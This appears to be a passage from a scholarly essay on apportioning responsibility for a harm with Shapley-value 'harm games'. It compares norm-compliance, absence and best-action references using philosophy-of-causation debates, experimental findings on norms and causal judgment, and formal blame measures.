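M's share of 10 depends partly on M's physical effect on the loss and partly on M's job, which was to throttle traffic. A duty that comes with a position is called a role responsibility. People disagree about whether such duties belong in judgments of causation or only in judgments of blame.

A contributor can also neglect its role without adding to the harm. Suppose the throttle was broken, so the service would have lost 20 even if M had tried to use it. A's share is then 20 and M's is zero. M still failed to do its job, and its operator has good reason to fix or replace it, but the failure made no difference to this loss. M is like the truck driver who would not have saved the cyclist by keeping a proper distance.

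Role responsibility can matter a second time when a court decides how serious each party's fault was. Ferey and Dehez describe an English case from 2001 in which Mrs. Webb, a bank employee, fell on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The court put the loss from the fall at £53,945 and the additional loss from the amputation at £112,008. It made the bank pay for the first loss and a quarter of the second, and the hospital pay for the rest.

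If the references are a maintained forecourt and competent medical advice, the Shapley value splits the loss from the amputation equally, and the hospital pays £56,004. The court made the hospital pay £84,006 because it considered the hospital much more responsible for the amputation. Ferey and Dehez describe the court's division as a weighted Shapley value whose weights reflect fault.

The hospital's duty to give competent advice therefore affects its payment in two ways. The duty sets the reference, which establishes that the amputation was avoidable, and the seriousness of the breach determines the hospital's weight. These can be separate considerations, since a small lapse and gross carelessness may cause the same injury. But if a court gave the hospital a higher weight merely because it breached its duty, it would be counting the same fact twice.

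## How norms enter judgments of causation

Norm compliance gives the silent monitor M a share of the loss because M had a duty to throttle traffic. Philosophers have debated, mostly using examples about plants, whether such a duty makes someone a cause of a loss or only the one to blame for it.

### The gardener and the neighbor

A gardener promises to water a homeowner's flowers during a hot week but forgets, and the flowers die. They would have lived if either the gardener or a neighbor had watered them, but only the gardener had promised to. Most people would say that the gardener's failure caused the flowers to die and the neighbor's did not, although the flowers depended on both in the same way.

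The philosopher Sarah McGrath presented this as a dilemma in 2005. If omissions are never causes, the gardener did not cause the flowers to die. If an omission is a cause whenever the missing act would have prevented the outcome, the neighbor also caused the flowers to die, as did everyone else who could have watered them. McGrath rejects both options and concludes that causation has a normative component. McGrath proposes that an omission causes an event only if the missing act would have been a normal way of preventing it. The promise makes the gardener's watering normal in this sense.

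The norm-compliance reference gives the same verdicts. If we count the flowers' death as a harm of 1, the gardener's share is 1 and the neighbor's is 0. Under the absence reference, both shares are 0 because neither of them did anything.

*Cause by Omission and Norm* defends the appeal to norms and reports experiments in support of it. *Absence and Abnormality* argues that mechanisms built on double prevention, in which one event removes something that was preventing the outcome, are counterexamples. In a mousetrap, for example, releasing the catch lets the bar snap shut. The absence of the catch seems to be one of the causes of the mouse's death, yet it violates no norm, because the trap is working as designed. This matters less in a harm game, where the contributors are parties rather than components of a mechanism, and we can ask whether anyone should have set the trap.

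### Causes as targets for intervention

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) extend the role of norms beyond omissions by asking what judgments of causation are for. A student who failed a test would have done better if a lion had eaten her teacher, and also if she herself had drunk less the night before. Both statements may be true, but only the second is useful to her. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that calling something "the cause" picks out a factor that would be suitable to change, and that people find such factors by looking for departures from what is normal.

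"Normal" here covers what usually happens, what people ought to do and how a device is supposed to work. Suppose a journal's reviewer rejects a paper for using the word "and" more than three times on a page. The author could look for another reviewer or stop writing "and", but only looking for another reviewer is likely to help with the next paper. If the abnormal factor is wrongful conduct, correcting it avoids burdening someone who behaved well. If it is a misplaced part, putting it back is less likely to disrupt the rest of the machine than moving a correctly placed part.

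An earlier experiment by Knobe, which they cite, uses a case similar to that of the gardener and the neighbor, set in a factory. One employee is supposed to oil a machine and forgets. A colleague, who is not supposed to oil it, doesn't do so either, and the machine breaks down. Each version of the question went to 35 participants, who rated their agreement from 0 to 6. Average agreement was 3.34 with the claim that the forgetful employee caused the breakdown and 0.37 with the same claim about the colleague.

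Hitchcock and Knobe's argument supports using norm compliance as the reference behavior when the aim is to prevent future accidents. Using it to divide the costs of a past accident requires a further reason to think that the party whose conduct should change should also pay.

### Ranking worlds by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, build these ideas into a formal definition. They start with a causal model, which consists of variables and equations showing how each variable depends on the others. In their version of the flower case, H is 1 if the weather is hot, W is 1 if the neighbor waters the flowers, and D is 1 if the flowers die. The equation is

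$$D = H \times (1 - W)$$

A world is a complete list of values for these variables. In the actual world the weather was hot, nobody watered, and the flowers died, so (H, W, D) = (1, 0, 1).

To show that something was a cause, we need a witness, a world where the candidate cause is different and the outcome does not occur. The witness for the heat is (0, 0, 0), a cool week in which nobody waters and the flowers live. The witness for the failure to water is (1, 1, 0), a hot week in which someone waters and the flowers live. Both are causes under an earlier definition by Halpern and Pearl. That definition also lets us, within limits, hold other variables at chosen values when we construct a witness, which helps when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome.

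Halpern and Hitchcock then add a ranking of worlds by how normal they are, and require that

$$s_{\text{witness}} \succeq s_{\text{actual}}$$

The symbol ⪰ means "at least as normal as". A candidate is not a cause if all its witnesses fail this test. If several candidates pass, we are more inclined to call one a cause the more normal its best witness is, so causation is graded.

The definition leaves the ranking open, so it can represent four positions that philosophers have taken on omissions:

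| Position | How normal is the world where the neighbor waters? | Did the failure to water cause the death? |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes (Beebee, Moore) | less normal than what happened | no |
| Omissions are secondary causes (Dowe, Hall) | at least as normal as what happened, but less normal than a cool week | yes, but less than the heat |
| Omissions are full causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | about as normal as a cool week | yes, about as much as the heat |
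| It depends on duty (McGrath) | at least as normal as what happened, if the neighbor was supposed to water | only if the neighbor was supposed to water |

All four camps can agree on the equation and disagree only about the ranking, just as parties to a harm game can agree on the harm function H and still disagree about the reference profile.

Halpern and Hitchcock accept that this makes causation partly subjective. In a companion paper, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), they locate the objective part in the causal model, which describes what would happen under each intervention. They don't think all rankings are equally defensible. A lawyer who argues that a defendant caused a harm has to defend the choice of what counts as normal.

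We also have to be able to identify the norm before we know who caused what. As Halpern and Hitchcock point out, we can't apply a rule like "don't cause problems" until we have settled the causal question it was supposed to help with. Likewise, in a harm game we can't set A's reference to "whatever would not contribute to an overload", because we need the calculation to find out what A contributed.

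### Where a ranking differs from a reference profile

We can think of the reference profile as the most normal world in such a ranking. If a contributor already behaves as it would in that world, changing only its behavior gives a less normal world, which cannot serve as a witness. The harm game gives that contributor a share of zero.

The match is imperfect because the witness only has to be as normal as the actual world. In the shared service, B sent 40 requests and could have prevented the loss by sending 20. Its quota permits both, so the world where B sends 20 is, by the rules, as normal as the actual world. B is therefore a cause, though A and M are better causes because their witnesses correct a violation. Under norm compliance, B's share is zero because we adopted the rule that a compliant act is its own reference.

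A ranking may also be partial, leaving some pairs of worlds unranked. Halpern and Hitchcock allow this because different kinds of normality can conflict. For example, A usually sends 60 requests, but its quota is 40. If A had sent 40, it would have followed the rule but broken its habit. Someone who cares about both might decline to rank that world against the actual one, and A would then fail the test for being a cause. The game, however, requires a single reference for A. As with A's promise to the hospital, an investigator can calculate the shares using either number, but has to choose one before sending anyone a bill.

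Sometimes several worlds tie for the most normal. Suppose two neighbors agree that one of them will water the flowers, without settling which, and neither does. The world where the first neighbor waters and the world where the second does are equally normal. Whichever neighbor waters in the world chosen as the reference gets a share of 1. Averaging the two games gives each neighbor one half, which seems fair, but averaging is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the ranking.

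The seriousness of a violation can also affect grades without affecting shares. In a legal example that Halpern and Hitchcock analyze, Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he was malicious. On their account, Anne is a cause in both cases, but she ranks above a careless Bob and below a malicious one, because malice is a more serious departure from normal conduct. Under norm compliance, Anne and Bob each have a share of one half in both cases, because both acts were necessary for the fire. A court that wants to give Bob a larger share for malice has to add weights for fault, as the English court did with the negligent hospital.

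### The pen case

The best-known experiment on norms and causation uses a story set in a philosophy department, where the receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist can't write down an important message because no pens are left.

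In 2008, Knobe and Fraser asked participants whether the professor caused the problem and whether the assistant did. Hitchcock and Knobe give the average ratings as 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant, on a scale from 1 to 7. Halpern and Hitchcock give 2.2 and −1.2, on a scale from −3 to 3. Both figures for the assistant are 1.2 below the midpoint, but those for the professor are 1.2 and 2.2 above it, so one of the papers probably contains an error. When Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment, the ratings were 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant, a smaller difference in the same direction. In a version where everyone may take pens, the ratings were 3.0 for the professor and 3.53 for the assistant.

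In the harm game for this case, the problem counts as a harm of 1 and occurs only if both people take a pen. Under absence, the reference is that neither takes a pen, and each has a share of one half. Under norm compliance, the professor's reference is to leave the pens alone and the assistant's is to take one, so the professor's share is 1 and the assistant's is 0. Under usual behavior, there is nothing to divide, because professors and assistants both usually take pens.

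Roxborough and Cumby tested habit against rules more directly in 2009. They kept the rule but told participants that assistants never took pens and professors always did. If participants judged by usual behavior alone, they would attribute the whole problem to the assistant. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) report in *Normality and actual causal strength* that participants still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

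### When both acts are needed and when either is enough

Icard and colleagues then varied how the acts combine. In one of their stories, Billy and Suzy enter a room with a motion detector. In some versions it goes off only if two people are there, and in others one person is enough. Suzy is always supposed to be in the room, while Billy is supposed to be there in some versions and forbidden in others. Three other stories had the same structure. They recruited 480 participants, dropped 54 who failed comprehension questions, and asked the rest how strongly they agreed that Billy caused the outcome.

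When the outcome needed both acts, Billy's average rating was 5.61 if he broke a rule and 3.37 if he did not. When either act was enough, the pattern reversed, with averages of 3.25 if he broke a rule and 4.18 if he did not.

Livengood, Sytsma and Rose, in *Following the FAD*, described a computer system that crashes if two people log in at once. Company policy permits Lauren to log in and forbids Jane, but both do. Seventy-two participants gave Jane an average causal rating of 5.21 and Lauren 2.42. When the story left out the policy, another 71 participants gave each of them an average of 2.70. In a later study, the system crashed if anyone logged in, and Lauren did so alone. Sixty-one participants gave her an average rating of 2.70 when no rule was stated and 5.56 after they learned that she had broken one.

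We can calculate the shares for all of these cases, counting each outcome as 1:

| Case | Person rated | Share under absence | Share under norm compliance | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pens, professors forbidden | professor | ½ | 1 | 4.05 |
| | assistant | ½ | 0 | 2.51 |
| Pens, everyone permitted | professor | ½ | 0 | 3.00 |
| | assistant | ½ | 0 | 3.53 |
| Both acts needed | Billy, forbidden | ½ | 1 | 5.61 |
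| | Billy, following the rules | ½ | 0 | 3.37 |
| Either act enough | Billy, forbidden | ½ | 0 | 3.25 |
| | Billy, following the rules | ½ | 0 | 4.18 |
| Two logins crash the system | Jane, forbidden | ½ | 1 | 5.21 |
| | Lauren, permitted | ½ | 0 | 2.42 |
| Same, no policy stated | each of them | ½ | 0 | 2.70 |
| One login crashes the system | Lauren, no policy stated | 1 | 0 | 2.70 |
| | Lauren, forbidden | 1 | 1 | 5.56 |

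When either person's presence is enough to set off the detector and Billy is forbidden to enter the room, the norm-compliance reference has Suzy in the room and Billy outside it. Suzy sets off the detector by herself, so the outcome also occurs in the reference and there is nothing to divide. Halpern and Hitchcock's definition gives a similar result. The detector stays silent only if both people are absent, and that world is more normal than the actual one with respect to Billy but less normal with respect to Suzy. The two worlds are therefore not comparable in normality, so neither person is a cause.

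The ratings measure agreement rather than shares, so we can only compare patterns. Absence fits the ratings poorly, because it gives one half in eleven of the thirteen rows, while the ratings in those rows range from 2.42 to 5.61. Norm compliance fits much better. The four people it assigns the whole outcome to all have ratings above the neutral point of 4, although the professor's is only just above it. Of the nine with a zero share, only Billy has a rating above 4, in the case where either act was enough and he followed the rules.

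### Where the ratings don't behave like shares

Norm compliance does not predict the change in the assistant's rating. When the department allowed professors to take pens, the assistant's rating rose from 2.51 to 3.53, even though the rules for assistants had not changed and the assistant's share is zero in both versions. The professor's and assistant's ratings add up to 6.56 in one version and 6.53 in the other, almost as if participants were dividing a fixed total. Participants could also have used the norm as their reference when someone had broken a rule and absence when nobody had, which would move the assistant's share from 0 to ½. But Lauren's rating should then have risen in the same way when the story left out the company's policy, and it rose only from 2.42 to 2.70.

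Larger experiments count against the idea that causes share a fixed total of causal responsibility. In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022), 1,000 participants read stories in which two people's acts were both needed for an outcome. In one story, Sam and Brook take a library's last two copies of a new book, and in some versions one or both sneak their copy out because they owe late fees. Breaking a rule raised Sam's causal rating by 2.30 points if Brook had followed the rules and by 2.75 points if Brook had broken them too. In a second experiment, 3,000 participants read about a machine with two wires or an alien with two organs. A malfunction raised a part's rating by 0.98 points if the other part was working properly and by 1.55 points if it was not.

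Shares under norm compliance change in the opposite way. Breaking the rules raises Sam's share from 0 to 1 if Brook follows them, but only from 0 to ½ if Brook breaks them too, because the two then split the harm. Gill and colleagues conclude that people do not treat causation as a fixed amount to divide among the causes. They excluded many participants, 2,060 in the second experiment alone, but both experiments showed the same pattern.

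Icard and colleagues offer a model that predicts these results. They suggest that people judge a cause by imagining possibilities, and that normal ones come to mind more often. Let p be the probability that someone imagines Billy acting as he did, and q the same probability for Suzy. If they imagine Billy not acting, they check whether the outcome would still have happened. If they imagine him acting, they check whether his act would have been enough, given what they imagine Suzy doing. Billy's causal strength is then

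$$\text{both needed: } 1 - p + pq \qquad\qquad \text{either enough: } p$$

Forbidding Billy's act lowers p. This raises his causal strength when both acts are needed for the outcome and lowers it when either act alone is enough, as in the experiment.

We might hope to reproduce this in a harm game by using the same probabilities as a random reference, so that outside a coalition Billy acts with probability p and Suzy with probability q. Billy's Shapley share is then

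$$\text{both needed: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(1+q) \qquad\qquad \text{either enough: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(1-q)$$

Suppose that p is 0.8 if Billy's act is allowed and 0.2 if it is forbidden, and that q is 0.8. When both acts are needed, breaking the rule raises his causal strength from 0.84 to 0.96 and his share from 0.18 to 0.72. When either act is enough, his causal strength falls from 0.8 to 0.2, but his share rises from 0.02 to 0.08. The share measures how far Billy's conduct moved the outcome from the reference, so it always rises as p falls, and no choice of probabilities will make the game match the ratings when either act is enough.

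This means that we can't justify a set of shares by saying that they match how people judge causation. It isn't a defect in the game, which has to divide the harm among contributors, a task that participants in these experiments were never given.

### Causation or accountability?

Samland and Waldmann argued in 2016 that the effect in the pen case comes from how participants understand the question. They may take "Who caused the problem?" to mean "Who is accountable for it?", and the professor is the obvious answer to that. Norms could then affect their ratings without affecting their causal beliefs. Other psychologists, such as Alicke, think the wish to blame someone distorts the causal judgment itself.

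Hitchcock and Knobe tested the role of blame in a study with 3,422 participants. In one story, a hospital forbids the use of a drug for kidney problems because of its side effects. A doctor approves it anyway, a pharmacist also signs off, and the patient recovers. Nobody can be to blame for a recovery, yet participants gave the doctor an average rating of 3.9 as its cause and the pharmacist 2.5. In another story, two wires touch a battery and cause a short circuit. The wire that was not supposed to touch the battery got 4.9 and the other got 2.7. The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same differences.

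The wires case is better evidence against the blame explanation than the doctor case. The doctor's rating of 3.9 is slightly below the neutral point, so participants on the whole did not agree that the doctor caused the recovery, though they more strongly rejected the claim that the pharmacist did. Icard and colleagues' reversed result is also hard to explain by blame, because Billy got a lower causal rating when he had behaved worse.

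Livengood and colleagues have evidence on the other side. When Lauren's login alone crashed the system and the story mentioned no rule, participants gave 2.70 to the claim that she "caused the system to crash". A separate group of 60 participants gave 4.03 to the claim that the system crashed "because Lauren logged in". The facts were the same, so the word "caused" seems to add something that participants were unwilling to say about her. Livengood and colleagues think that this added meaning is close to responsibility, and that it is part of what people mean by "cause" rather than a sign that participants are misreading the question.

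The pattern may also reflect what is useful to say. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) models a speaker who mentions one cause to a listener who will then try to control the outcome. It is most helpful to mention the unusual factor when the outcome needs both, and the usual factor when either is enough. This matches the reversal that Icard and colleagues found, and it requires only that speakers choose well among causes.

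### Objections to defaults in causation

Blanchard and Schaffer, in *Cause without Default*, object to making causation depend on defaults. They argue that many of the puzzles that seem to require defaults come from badly chosen causal models, and they attribute the influence of norms to a general tendency to think of some alternatives more readily than others. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a drink that turns out to contain no poison. The original definition of causation counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, which seems wrong. Ranking worlds by normality removes the problem, but so does adding a variable to the model for whether the antidote neutralized any poison, and Halpern and Hitchcock concede that the second solution may be preferable.

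Even with a better model, a harm game still needs a reference profile. But for each reference profile r, we ask a different question, namely why the harm was H(a) rather than H(r). Someone who agrees with Blanchard and Schaffer can say that every such question has an objective answer, and that norms only help us decide which to ask.

Livengood and colleagues agree that norms belong in a theory of ordinary causal judgment but think Halpern and Hitchcock include the wrong ones. As they read it, Halpern and Hitchcock's theory makes Lauren a cause of the two-person crash because not logging in would have been just as normal for her, but participants disagreed that she was a cause. Livengood and colleagues propose treating whatever a person is permitted to do as normal for that person and leaving out statistical norms. This is the rule that makes a compliant act its own reference, and they based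 it on experiments rather than concerns about fairness.

Their evidence against using habit as the reference is strong for cases like Lauren's. In the version where she crashed the system alone, they told some participants that she often logged in and others that she rarely did. When no rule was stated, her average rating was 2.36 if she often logged in and 2.93 if she rarely did, both well below neutral. With her usual behavior as the reference, her share would have been 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Information about how often other people logged in made even less difference.

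However, Icard and colleagues found that frequency did matter in a second experiment, with 370 participants after exclusions. When both events were needed, an unlikely event received a causal rating of 5.58 and a likely one 4.58. When either was enough, the likely event received the higher rating. Their stories included a dice game and a sprinkler, and permission does not apply to dice or sprinklers, so frequency may matter mainly when there is nobody to hold to a rule.

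### If norms belong only to blame

Even if the skeptics are right that causation has nothing to do with norms, calculating causal shares with a norm-free reference and adjusting them for fault afterwards creates two problems. With absence as the reference, A, B and M start with shares of 10, 10 and 0. B did nothing wrong, so we excuse B, but we must then decide whether B's 10 should go to A or stay with whoever suffered the loss. M did something wrong, but its share stays at zero whatever multiplier we apply for fault.

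We could give M a causal share without mentioning its duty by counting everyone who was able to stop the traffic. If the owner, the hosting company and one engineer could each have stopped it, there are six contributors. Each has a share of 3.33 when the reference is that the agents send nothing and all the others intervene. Only A and M are at fault, and their shares total 6.67. The adjustment for fault now has to reassign the remaining 13.33, two thirds of the loss, from parties that did nothing wrong.

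Even then, the adjustment needs more than a list of who was at fault. The owner of the cricket ground caused the injury under the absence reference and was at fault for the low wall, but a lawful wall would not have stopped the ball either. To excuse the owner, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened under due care, so we need the norm-compliance reference again at the second stage.

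If norms do belong in causation, a division based on norm compliance needs no separate adjustment to exclude B or include M. But people who disagree about the norms will then disagree about who caused the harm. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong found that opponents and supporters of abortion gave different causal judgments about the same acts. People also infer norms from statements about what caused an outcome, as in experiments by Kirfel and others that Gill and colleagues cite. If an investigator uses the absence reference and reports that B "caused half of the loss", many readers will conclude that B broke a rule.

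## Assuming that everyone else would have minimized the harm

Researchers who build formal measures of responsibility often avoid disputes about norms by asking what each contributor could have done, whether or not any rule required it. In their models, contributors outside a coalition do whatever would make the harm smallest or least likely. This is the best-action reference, which split the shared-service loss equally among A, B and M.

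### What outsiders do when a coalition forms

Game theorists have disagreed since the 1940s about what the players outside a coalition do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the first answer, assumed that these players try to keep the coalition's payoff as low as possible, and valued the coalition at the payoff it could guarantee itself even then (Gromova, Marova and Gromov, 2019, *A substitute for the classical Neumann–Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games*). Economists later objected that outsiders rarely have only this aim. A firm outside a cartel, for example, wants to make money rather than ruin the cartel.

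*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) lists several alternatives, including that each outsider acts alone and that the outsiders form a single rival coalition. The paper's own approach lets a coalition assign probabilities to the ways the outsiders might group together. *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (Atay and Trudeau, 2024) rejects the assumption that outsiders are hostile and assumes that they do what is jointly best for themselves.

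In a harm game, a coalition's value is a harm, so outsiders who minimize it are helping everyone. Assuming that outsiders minimize a coalition's value may therefore be too generous here, though it seemed too hostile for a business venture. If we instead assume that outsiders do what is best for themselves, a firm that pollutes a river because it is cheap would keep polluting, which is close to the usual-behavior reference.

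### Two cars on a snowy road

Mu and Najib justify the best-action reference by supposing that the agents, looking back, would prefer to have avoided the bad outcome. They also appeal to the principle that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it could have acted differently. Their characteristic function is

$$v(S) = \min_{\sigma_{N \setminus S}} \Pr(\text{bad outcome} \mid \sigma_S,\, \sigma_{N \setminus S})$$

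Here σ lists the agents' strategies, which give the probability of each action in each situation. Only the agents outside S choose new ones.

In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, and neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would have failed to stop car 1 with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6.

| Who acts as they actually did | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
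|---|---|---|
| both cars | | 1 |
| car 1 | car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| car 2 | car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| neither | both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Car 1 adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 when it arrives first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 when it arrives second, so its share is the average, 0.64. Car 2 adds 0.08 when it arrives first and 0.4 when it arrives second, so its share is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because the cars might have crashed even if both had braked. As Mu and Najib point out, car 1 has the larger share because it was more likely to be able to stop.

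Under the absence reference, each car's share is 0.5 no matter how well it brakes, because a crash needs both cars and removing either one prevents it. The shares add up to 1 because staying off the road would have removed the remaining risk of 0.12. The cars in Mu and Najib's model can only brake or not brake, so the model treats that risk as unavoidable.

The norm-compliance reference gives a third answer. Car 1 is driving west and car 2 is driving north, so car 1 approaches from car 2's right. In many countries, drivers at a junction without signs must give way to traffic from the right. If we apply only that rule, car 1 complied and car 2 should have braked.

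| Reference | Car 1 | Car 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Absence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Norm compliance, car 2 gives way | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

### A reference that changes with the coalition

Braking always makes a crash less likely, whatever the other car does. We could therefore have used a fixed reference profile in which both cars brake. In other cases, the least harmful action depends on what the others do, and so on which coalition we are considering:

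$$v(S) = \min_{x_{N \setminus S}} H(a_S,\, x_{N \setminus S})$$

Suppose two drivers meet head-on in a narrow lane. They pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both swerve to their own left. Driver 1 swerves right, as the law requires, but driver 2 swerves left, and they collide.

| Who acts as they actually did | Driver 1 swerves | Driver 2 swerves | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | right | right | no |
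| driver 1 | right | right | no |
| driver 2 | left | left | no |
| both | right | left | yes |

Each driver's share is one half. Driver 1 obeyed the law and did what any driving instructor would recommend, but could have avoided the collision by making the same mistake as driver 2. Driver 1's reference behavior is therefore to swerve right in the first row and left in the third.

No fixed profile gives this result. Driver 2's share is 1 if the reference has both drivers swerve right, and driver 1's share is 1 if it has both swerve left. If the reference has them swerve to different sides, it already includes the collision, so there is nothing to divide.

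With this reference, no share can be negative. Each contributor who joins a coalition leaves fewer outsiders to reduce the harm, so the coalition's value never falls. A contributor's share is zero only if, for every coalition of the others, the remaining outsiders could have kept the harm just as low without that contributor's help. Driver 1 does not meet this demanding condition, so driver 1's share is positive.

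The best-action reference does have an advantage when nobody could have prevented the harm alone. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, discuss death row prisoners in the United States, where many states spare a prisoner only if both the clemency board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, each can truthfully say that the other's refusal was enough to prevent clemency. Jiang and Naumov hold an agent responsible only if it had an action that would have guaranteed prevention, so neither is responsible, and they call this a responsibility gap. In the harm game, each has a share of one half because the two together could have spared the prisoner.

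### When a better action brings more blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues assign blame by letting the members of a coalition switch to their best policies while everyone else keeps their own. A coalition's value is then the harm its members could have prevented:

$$v^*(S) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$$

Atay and Trudeau call v* the dual of v. Reversing the convention again leaves the shares unchanged, so they match Mu and Najib's when the harm and the available actions are the same. In the snow example, car 1 could have reduced the risk of a crash by 0.8, car 2 by 0.4, and both together by 0.88. Their shares are again 0.64 and 0.24.

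Triantafyllou and colleagues found that an agent can receive more blame for a better action. In their example, two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2, and the team receives a reward:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both agents choose 0. The team receives nothing and falls short of the best possible reward by 2. Either agent could have prevented this shortfall alone by choosing 2, so each has a share of 1. Now suppose agent 1 chooses 1 instead. The team receives 0.9 and the shortfall drops to 1.1. But agent 2 can no longer improve the result, so its share is 0 and agent 1's share is 1.1, which means agent 1 receives more blame after making a choice that helped the team.

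By choosing 1, agent 1 takes away agent 2's chance to reduce the harm, which increases agent 1's share under the Shapley value even though agent 2 did not use that chance. The changing reference does not cause this, because a fixed profile in which both agents choose 2 gives the same shares.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that any method has this conflict if it divides the whole shortfall, treats agents with identical effects alike, and gives zero to agents that could not have helped. They tested the effect in a simulated grid where one agent steered and another could override it at a penalty. The second agent planned its overrides using a model of the first. It performed best when that model was correct, but its Shapley share was not lowest then. If the shares themselves were penalties, the second agent could benefit from performing worse for the team.

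### Blaming the more capable

If car i fails to stop with probability fᵢ when it brakes, car 2's share in the snow is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - f_2)(1 + f_1)$$

If car 2 could always stop, its share would rise from 0.24 to 0.6 and car 1's would fall from 0.64 to 0.4. Mu and Najib consider this reasonable because car 2 could then have avoided the crash. But if car 2 had no working brakes, its share would be zero and car 1's would be 0.8. An owner who lets a car's brakes wear out would reduce that car's share and increase the other car's.

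We can prevent this by treating maintenance as one of the owner's actions. If proper maintenance would have made car 2's brakes completely reliable, its share is 0.6, no matter how worn they were on the day. But then we have to decide how far back to look for things someone could have done better.

Jiang and Naumov give a real example in which the model's starting point matters. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit him from behind. In their model, the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so the vehicles collide whenever the uncle brakes. He could have avoided the collision by driving on, so his share is 1 and the lorry driver's is 0. If the model starts earlier, when the lorry driver was choosing how closely to follow, either of them could have prevented the collision, so each has a share of one half. If we also use norm compliance as the reference, and the law required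 the uncle to brake and the lorry driver to keep a distance, the lorry driver's share is 1.

The best-action reference can also reduce a wrongdoer's share by spreading responsibility among bystanders. Suppose an arsonist starts a fire in front of nine people, each of whom could put it out with an extinguisher they have. The building burns only if all ten act as they did, so each has a share of one tenth. Adding bystanders would reduce the arsonist's share further.

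Sometimes the least harmful action is forbidden. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at an intersection while driving below the speed limit. One ran a stop sign but, they stipulate, could not have avoided the accident. The other would probably have avoided it by speeding. A method based only on outcomes assigns more blame to the driver who obeyed the law. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge this common objection and suggest that rule-based blame could complement their approach.

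### Taking account of cost

One way to answer these objections is to reduce the blame when preventing the harm would have been costly. Friedenberg and Halpern do this by extending a definition for single agents by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. For a group G and one alternative the group could have brought about, the degree of blame is

$$\delta \times \frac{N - \max(c_{\text{alt}} - c_{\text{act}},\, 0)}{N}$$

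δ is how much less likely the harm would have been under the alternative, according to a chosen set of beliefs. If the alternative would not have made the harm less likely, δ is zero. The costs c_alt and c_act are what the alternative and the actual conduct cost the group, including the cost of coordinating. N is a number that determines how heavily cost counts, and here it does not mean the set of contributors. The group's blame is the highest value over all the alternatives available to it, and the Shapley value then divides the blame among individuals.

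Suppose an alternative would have reduced the probability of harm by 0.8 and cost the group an extra N/4. The group's blame for not choosing it is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If preventing the harm would have required someone to give up their life, the extra cost would be close to N and the blame close to zero. Compared with a method based only on the size of the harm, this one is less likely to blame people for not being heroic.

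The difficulty of coordinating affects blame in Friedenberg and Halpern's example of 100 fishermen, all of whom overfish a lake. The fish die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each fisherman rightly expects that at least ten others will, so changing his own behavior alone would make almost no difference. Under the best-action reference, each fisherman has a share of 0.01 because together they could have saved the fish. Friedenberg and Halpern would assign much less blame if the fishermen spoke different languages and could hardly have reached an agreement.

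In another example, a committee of seven needs four yes votes to pass a bill, and five members vote no. One of the five believed that each of the other members had a 60 percent chance of voting yes. She also believed that members could put pressure on the committee at a cost of 100 each, and that each member who did so would raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5 percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost her an additional 2,000. Given these beliefs and costs, her degree of blame is 0.073. Another of the five had the same beliefs, but changing her vote would have cost only an additional 500, and her degree of blame is 0.120.

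The sixth member voted yes but still has a degree of blame of 0.022, because she could have joined in pressing the others. Taking cost into account reduces the demand to prevent harm without removing it. All these figures also depend on N, and we still have no way to choose it. A high N means that sacrifices barely reduce blame, while a low N excuses people who would have had to make only a modest effort.

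### Taking account of knowledge

Driver 1 could not have known that driver 2 would swerve to the wrong side. Friedenberg and Halpern account for knowledge through the agents' beliefs, but allow us to replace an agent's actual beliefs with those it ought to have had. Otherwise, a drunk driver who sincerely believed it was safe to drive might escape blame. This makes the analysis depend on norms again, since we have to decide what people should believe.

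Baier, Funke and Majumdar, in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, distinguish between what a group could have prevented in hindsight and what it could have guaranteed with the knowledge it had. In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and one of them has a live bullet, but nobody knows who. In hindsight, the marksman with the live bullet could have saved the prisoner by not firing, so his share of the responsibility is 1. With the knowledge they had, the marksmen could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival only if all ten had held their fire, so each has a share of one tenth.

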